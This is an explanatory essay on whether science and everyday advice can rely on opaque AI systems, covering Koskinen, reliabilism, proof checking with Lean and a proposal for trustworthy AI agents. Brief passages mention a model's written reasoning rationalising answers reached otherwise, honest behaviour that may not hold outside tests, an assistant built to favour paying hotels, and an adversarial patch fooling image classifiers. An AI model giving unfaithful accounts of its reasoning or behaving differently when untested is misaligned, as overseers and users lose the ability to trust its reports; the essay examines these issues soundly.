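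1. Scientists depend on one another's work in ways that they lack the expertise to check, which is opaque dependence.
2. Such dependence is acceptable only within relationships of trust, which scientific communities control through training, peer review and record-keeping.
3. Trust of this kind makes sense only towards agents who can take responsibility for what they do.
4. AI systems are not such agents, and nobody understands an opaque AI system well enough to take full responsibility for it.

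Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of why science that relies on AI systems is acceptable. She grants that the systems are very useful, and she does not conclude that the science's results are wrong.

She argues that trust is unavoidable because even the checks on scientists require it. Peer review, for instance, works only if reviewers read carefully and do not steal ideas. Scientists also have to trust one another's value judgements. A cardiologist who sets a threshold for warning a patient must choose which error to risk. A researcher who sorts thousands of scans into healthy and diseased makes the same kind of choice, and the researcher's colleagues cannot review every one.

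Koskinen does not object to scientists using instruments they don't understand. When people cross a bridge, they trust the engineers and builders responsible for it. Similarly, an astronomer who cannot explain her telescope's detector can rely on it by trusting the engineers who designed it, because they understand it and can answer for their decisions.

This chain breaks if nobody understands the instrument. Koskinen borrows a distinction from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to someone who does not know everything relevant to how it works, and essentially opaque if human limitations prevent that person from finding out. The astronomer could study her detector, but nobody could follow all the computations in a large neural network.

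Koskinen gives an example of what such opacity can hide. Researchers designed a small, round, colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster in almost any scene that contained it, and it is not entirely clear why it works. A scientist would notice if her software mistook a seagull for a toaster, but she might miss a less absurd error. No engineer could have assured her that the software was free of such errors.

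One way to repair the chain would be to treat a scientist and her AI system as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that tools can become part of a person's mind, and that people need not monitor them any more than they monitor their own memories. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life. Historians do not accept recollections without question, and a scientist must justify her claim publicly, in a way that does not depend on how she thought of it. If the claim comes straight from an opaque system, she may have no such justification.

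### Replies that put reliability first

Five years before Koskinen's paper, Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, had argued that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computation even if they cannot survey every step of it. They did not discuss trust between responsible agents, but their argument gives Koskinen's critics a reason to reject her second premise, that opaque dependence is acceptable only within relationships of trust. They adapted Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Their version, which they call computational reliabilism, concerns computer simulations:

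If S believes p because of the results of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S is justified in believing p.

Goldman compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes one good cup, the next will probably be good too, while a good cup from a bad machine may just have been luck.

A scientist who cannot follow the computation needs evidence from outside it, and Durán and Formanek describe four sources:

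- **Verification and validation**: verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations in its model, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis**: researchers build several different models and look for results that all of them share, which are less likely to come from one model's simplifications.
- **History**: how often similar simulations have succeeded or failed.
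- **Expert knowledge**: the judgement of specialists, which is weak evidence by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

A program that predicts how a heart will respond to a procedure could pass verification but fail validation. It might solve its equations correctly even though they describe tissue unlike the patient's.

Durán (2025) asks how scientists can justify relying on machine learning. In one of his examples, researchers used an AI system from the company BenevolentAI to identify an existing drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. They needed reasons for preferring baricitinib to other drugs and for thinking the system was reliable. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* separates these questions about reliance from an "extra factor" in trust, which concerns moral motives. It treats computational reliabilism as the main rival to transparency as a basis for reliance.

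Koskinen agrees that computational reliabilism describes current practice well, but objects that it does not distinguish trust from reliance or specify who is responsible for the results. Only people who already think that trust is necessary will find this objection persuasive. A more serious difficulty is that Durán and Formanek require the methods that establish a simulation's reliability to be reliable themselves. Each method therefore needs another to establish its reliability, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

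Relying on evidence of a system's reliability often still requires trusting people. Suppose a company wants to show that its assistant gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one answer in 1,000. Even if the testers find no dangerous answers, they need to check about 3,000, because a system with exactly that error rate would get through 3,000 without a mistake about 5% of the time. A heart patient using the assistant cannot repeat the test, so he has to trust that whoever ran it chose the questions fairly, marked the answers competently and reported every failure.

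*Of opaque oracles*, a direct reply to Koskinen, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to argue that people who rely on an opaque system need it to be reliable but do not need to trust it. However, they do need trustworthy researchers to have tested it adequately. Scientists therefore still need to trust each other, but they can trust those who tested the system even if nobody fully understands it.

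Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. If Koskinen's argument required somebody to understand how aspirin worked, it would have ruled out a sensible treatment. But aspirin tablets all contain the same substance, whereas an AI assistant answers a different question each time and its developer may replace the model.

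Philosophers disagree about how much a good record can justify. Duede (2022) argues that past success alone cannot justify relying on deep learning, whether that success is the technology's in general or one model's on new data. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, is more sympathetic to the philosopher Sam Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust unexplainable AI if they have good evidence from past cases. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how similar the next case is to the past ones. AlphaFold2 makes one kind of prediction, so its results on thousands of proteins are good evidence of how it will do on another ordinary protein, whereas a general assistant's success with insurance policies is poor evidence that it can interpret heartbeats.

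Even when a system is very reliable, it is unclear what scientists know when they accept its results. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) points out that three plausible claims conflict: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established principles; and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third, drawing on a theory that scientific knowledge is more than what individuals know. The heart patient could accept a similar answer, since he already benefits from medical knowledge that no single doctor has.

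### Whether taking responsibility requires understanding

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, agrees with Koskinen that science needs trust between people, but rejects her claim that nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque system. As he reads her, taking responsibility requires fully understanding how the system works internally. He thinks it is enough that someone can design, monitor and control the system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures.

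He gives two comparisons. Parents answer for the damage their three-year-old does, although they don't understand everything that happens in the child's brain. Nobody fully understands a researcher's mind either, not even the researcher, so Koskinen's standard would prevent scientists from trusting one another.

The child is a weak example because his parents may have to pay for a broken window, but that is no reason to believe what he says about an electrocardiogram. In a reply that Peters quotes, Koskinen similarly said that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for tools without being able to take informed responsibility for the results. Informed responsibility requires somebody who can explain on request how the tool sorted the data and what criteria it applied in individual cases.

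The comparison with human minds is harder to answer. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to plaques in a particular region, says she has trained on thousands of scans, and mentions that her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. Her colleagues would accept these as good reasons, although they cannot be sure that the plaques actually led her to the diagnosis.

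Software can give similar reasons for an AI system's diagnosis by estimating how much each feature of the scan contributed to it. Developers can test the estimate by masking those features and checking whether the system does worse. Peters concedes that no single such method is foolproof. He suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, and that AI-based research may deserve somewhat less trust than purely human research and still be acceptable.

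Koskinen and Peters are partly discussing different reasons for accepting a diagnosis. If the radiologist's colleagues can see the plaques and judge what they mean, she has given them a public justification, and what went on in her mind doesn't matter. This supports Koskinen. If they accept the diagnosis because of her training and accuracy, they are judging her much as they would judge a tested machine, which supports Peters. The patient cannot read the scan, so he can rely only on her training and accuracy.

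Peters also points out that scientists can often avoid the problem. On well-structured data, simple models that people can understand completely often do as well as complex ones. A hospital could use such a model to predict complications from a table of test results. But no fully transparent model can do what a modern chat assistant does, so this is less help to someone who wants to discuss his heart health in ordinary language.

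### Trusting things that are not agents

Nguyen argues that people can trust things that aren't agents, because in one ordinary sense, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will work. A climber who trusts her rope thinks about the climb rather than the rope. Nguyen and his wife share a shopping list on their phones, and whoever is at the shop simply buys what is on it. People can feel betrayed by a tool they trust this way because they have made it part of how they think and act, so its failure is like a lapse in their own memory.

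An AI assistant can easily become a tool that people trust without question. Nobody has time to check everything, and a person who verified every answer would gain little from asking. But Nguyen warns that skipping these checks also lets errors spread. He describes a kind of gullibility in which people let outside things into their thinking too readily.

His account therefore shows that people can trust an AI system, but it does not show when they should. Koskinen similarly distinguishes feeling trust in an instrument from being justified in relying on it. Nguyen's climber still has to decide whether an old rope is safe, and for that she needs to know how worn it is, whatever its manufacturer intended. She can look for fraying, but the heart patient may see no sign that an update has made his assistant worse.

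Other philosophers define trustworthiness in ways that allow machines to have it. *Beyond the algorithm* describes an account by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. In their view, an AI system's obligations come from its functions, both those its designers intended and those it acquired through a history of successful performance. Goodwill can make something more trustworthy, but it isn't required.

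This account fits a medical scanner well, but it fits less well with the travel assistant designed to favour hotels that pay. The assistant does exactly what its designers intended, yet the user would be wrong to trust its recommendations. Calling it untrustworthy requires another standard, such as what users reasonably expect it to do.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI systems do not qualify for trust because they have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for their actions. They do meet the conditions of a "rational" account, which treats trust as a prediction about behaviour, but Ryan thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust.

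Part of this dispute is about words, because the heart patient needs the same evidence that the answer is right whether he calls his attitude trust or reliance. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes avoiding the problem by reasoning about AI systems as if they were human informants, without claiming that they are. Philosophers could then ask Goldman's questions about competing AI advisers, as long as they took account of the differences, such as the fact that a human informant usually has something to lose.

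### When a computer can check the answer

Koskinen allows an important exception. A system's opacity does no harm if the system only suggests an idea and scientists then justify it by other means. For example, an AI system chose baricitinib, but clinical trials later tested the drug, so doctors did not have to rely on the system's reasons. Mathematics provides even clearer cases, since a proof is a public justification whoever or whatever produced it.

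Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The author's honesty, interests and past mistakes make no difference, so a proof that passes is as good from a known fraud as from a careful mathematician.

AI systems produced several proofs of this kind in late 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find good approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes the proof and mentions that it came with a formal version for Lean. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. That proof passed Lean too, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports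 in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

Another result reached its readers with more help from people. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that the time this takes must grow roughly with the square of the list's length, but an internal Anthropic model proved otherwise. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened its proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), which lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992.

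Readers who cannot follow that proof can still use the familiar cues, because two named experts understood it well enough to improve it and have staked their reputations on it. These experts can vouch for the proof even if nobody fully understands the model that found it. Koskinen's chain of trust therefore holds in this case, and her requirements for a public justification are met.

A proof checker removes the need for most of this trust, but not all of it. It verifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. Someone who had ordinary subtraction in mind could write a statement that passes the check but means something different from what they intended.

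Definitions can go wrong in subtler ways. The Unique Games Conjecture states that a certain problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast procedure can translate any problem in a large class called NP into it. If a formal definition left out the speed requirement, nearly every problem would count as NP-hard, because the procedure could simply solve the original problem, however long that took. A proof of the resulting statement would pass the check without establishing the conjecture.

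An expert therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, and experts can do it in public. They also need to know that Lean itself works and that the proof uses no unusual axioms, which they can check because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. A layperson has to trust these experts, but one careful reader who found a faulty definition could show it to everyone else.

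A checked proof may also give nobody any insight. Durán and Formanek discuss the idea that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that someone can check it in a finite time, and note that human limits restrict how much a person can survey. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), commenting on an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, points to problems where answers come without surveyable information about the steps. Lean can show whether such an answer is correct, but mathematicians may still want somebody to explain it.

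### How much advice resembles a proof

Some everyday advice is hard to produce but easy to check. If an assistant says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the user can multiply the two numbers. A programmer can run tests on the assistant's code, although the tests have to capture what she wants the code to do. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists and supports the point.

A proof checker can't settle the heart patient's question. Suppose an assistant recommends the procedure because it estimates a 30% chance that his extra beats are dangerous, which is above his threshold for acting. A program could confirm that 30% is above the threshold, but not that either number is right. The 30% depends on evidence about other patients and on whether he resembles them, and the threshold depends on how he weighs a missed danger against a false alarm.

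Partial checking is still worthwhile. Suppose the recommendation depends on four claims, and the assistant gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, all four are right about 81% of the time. If a patient can confirm two of them, such as the claims about his test results and a published guideline, the chance that all four are right rises to about 90%. He still needs a reason to believe the assistant about the other two.

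An assistant could help users by separating the claims they can check from those they can't. The claims they can't check would be no more reliable, but users would know which questions to take to an expert, such as a cardiologist. Users can often check most advice about code and calculation, but they usually can't check much of the advice they get about health, careers or relationships.

### A proposal to rebuild the missing cues

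*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) suggests how AI systems could earn trust on questions that no proof checker can settle. It covers systems that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and shape what people learn, for example by running experiments or reporting news. It proposes that these systems should show competence, make claims that others can prove wrong, and behave as an honest and careful inquirer would, with technical records to support all three.

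| Part of the proposal | Missing cue it would replace | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrable competence: tests supervised by experts, with minimum standards for each field | Track record | Whether the tests resemble the user's question |
| Falsifiability: a record of the evidence, the reasoning and what would overturn the conclusion | Giving reasons to others, a part of social accountability | Whether the stated reasoning really produced the answer |
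| Epistemically virtuous behaviour: truthfulness, admitting ignorance and revising mistaken beliefs | A person's honesty, and her hesitation when she is unsure | Whether the behaviour continues outside tests |
| Credentials: a secure record of the system's developer or owner, model version and main training data | Being identifiable, another part of social accountability | What anyone loses over a bad answer |
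| Provenance records: who created something, with what tools and on whose authority | Knowing whether sources that agree are independent | Whether the content is true |

The tests of competence would go beyond ordinary benchmarks. A system should be able to distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and to update related beliefs when one fact changes. If it learns there is a new pope, for instance, it may need to revise its account of the Catholic Church's views.

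Marchal and colleagues expect that if AI systems come to know more than people do, testers will have to judge whether the systems' reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent instead of checking whether their answers are right. This would weaken the cue that now matters most. Fluent systems can produce plausible reasoning even when they are wrong, so testers would do better to keep looking for predictions whose outcomes they can observe.

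Falsifiability comes closest to Koskinen's demand for public justification. A system would have to state which sources it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would make its conclusion false. An assistant that called the patient's extra heartbeats harmless might add that this would be wrong if a scan showed a weakened heart. The patient can't judge that claim himself, but he can ask a doctor about it, which is easier than asking her to assess the whole answer.

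A system's account of its reasoning may be false. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out often rationalises an answer it reached in some other way. They hope that research on models' internal workings will eventually let auditors check these accounts, but say the methods may not scale to the largest models. They also warn that users may ignore complex explanations, or trust a system more just because it offers one.

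Marchal and colleagues argue that a system which reliably behaves honestly and humbly does the same job as an honest person, whatever is going on inside it. Their view treats the system's honesty like a thermometer's accuracy, which people can rely on without trusting the thermometer. This is reasonable if the behaviour is reliable. But people value honesty in a colleague partly because it should hold in situations that nobody has tested, and tests cannot directly establish this for an AI system.

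The credentials could do much to preserve track records. If a secure marker identified the exact model version, users would not mistake a test of one version for a test of its replacement. Provenance records could help users judge agreement between AI agents. If five agents all relied on the same blog post, a good record would show that they count as one source.

Labels on content and records of who produced it would work only if most developers adopted them. Marchal and colleagues note that people could use a missing label to cast doubt on genuine content, and that governments or companies could use the records for surveillance. They also say that the records don't show whether the content is true.

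The proposal gives less attention to penalties and motives. A patient who knows which company made an assistant knows whom to blame, but the law determines whether that company loses anything. The proposal also asks developers to align systems with people's interest in gaining knowledge. This would give users some of the reason for trust that they get from sharing values with a human adviser, but companies would still have reasons to keep users engaged or favour their own products. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, recognise that developers may have to choose between serving users' long-term interests and making models that people want to use.

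In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) question whether any set of standards can make a system trustworthy. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands people through their relationships, and argue that trust in AI is a moral relationship with the people and institutions behind it. They hold that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system that meets every formal standard. They want developers to work with communities over long periods, starting at the design stage.

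Such a relationship would not tell the heart patient whether an answer was correct, but it could improve the evidence if people like him helped decide which patients the tests should include and which errors mattered most. It would also give him somebody to complain to, and the developer would have a reason to listen if they had to face the same community the next year.
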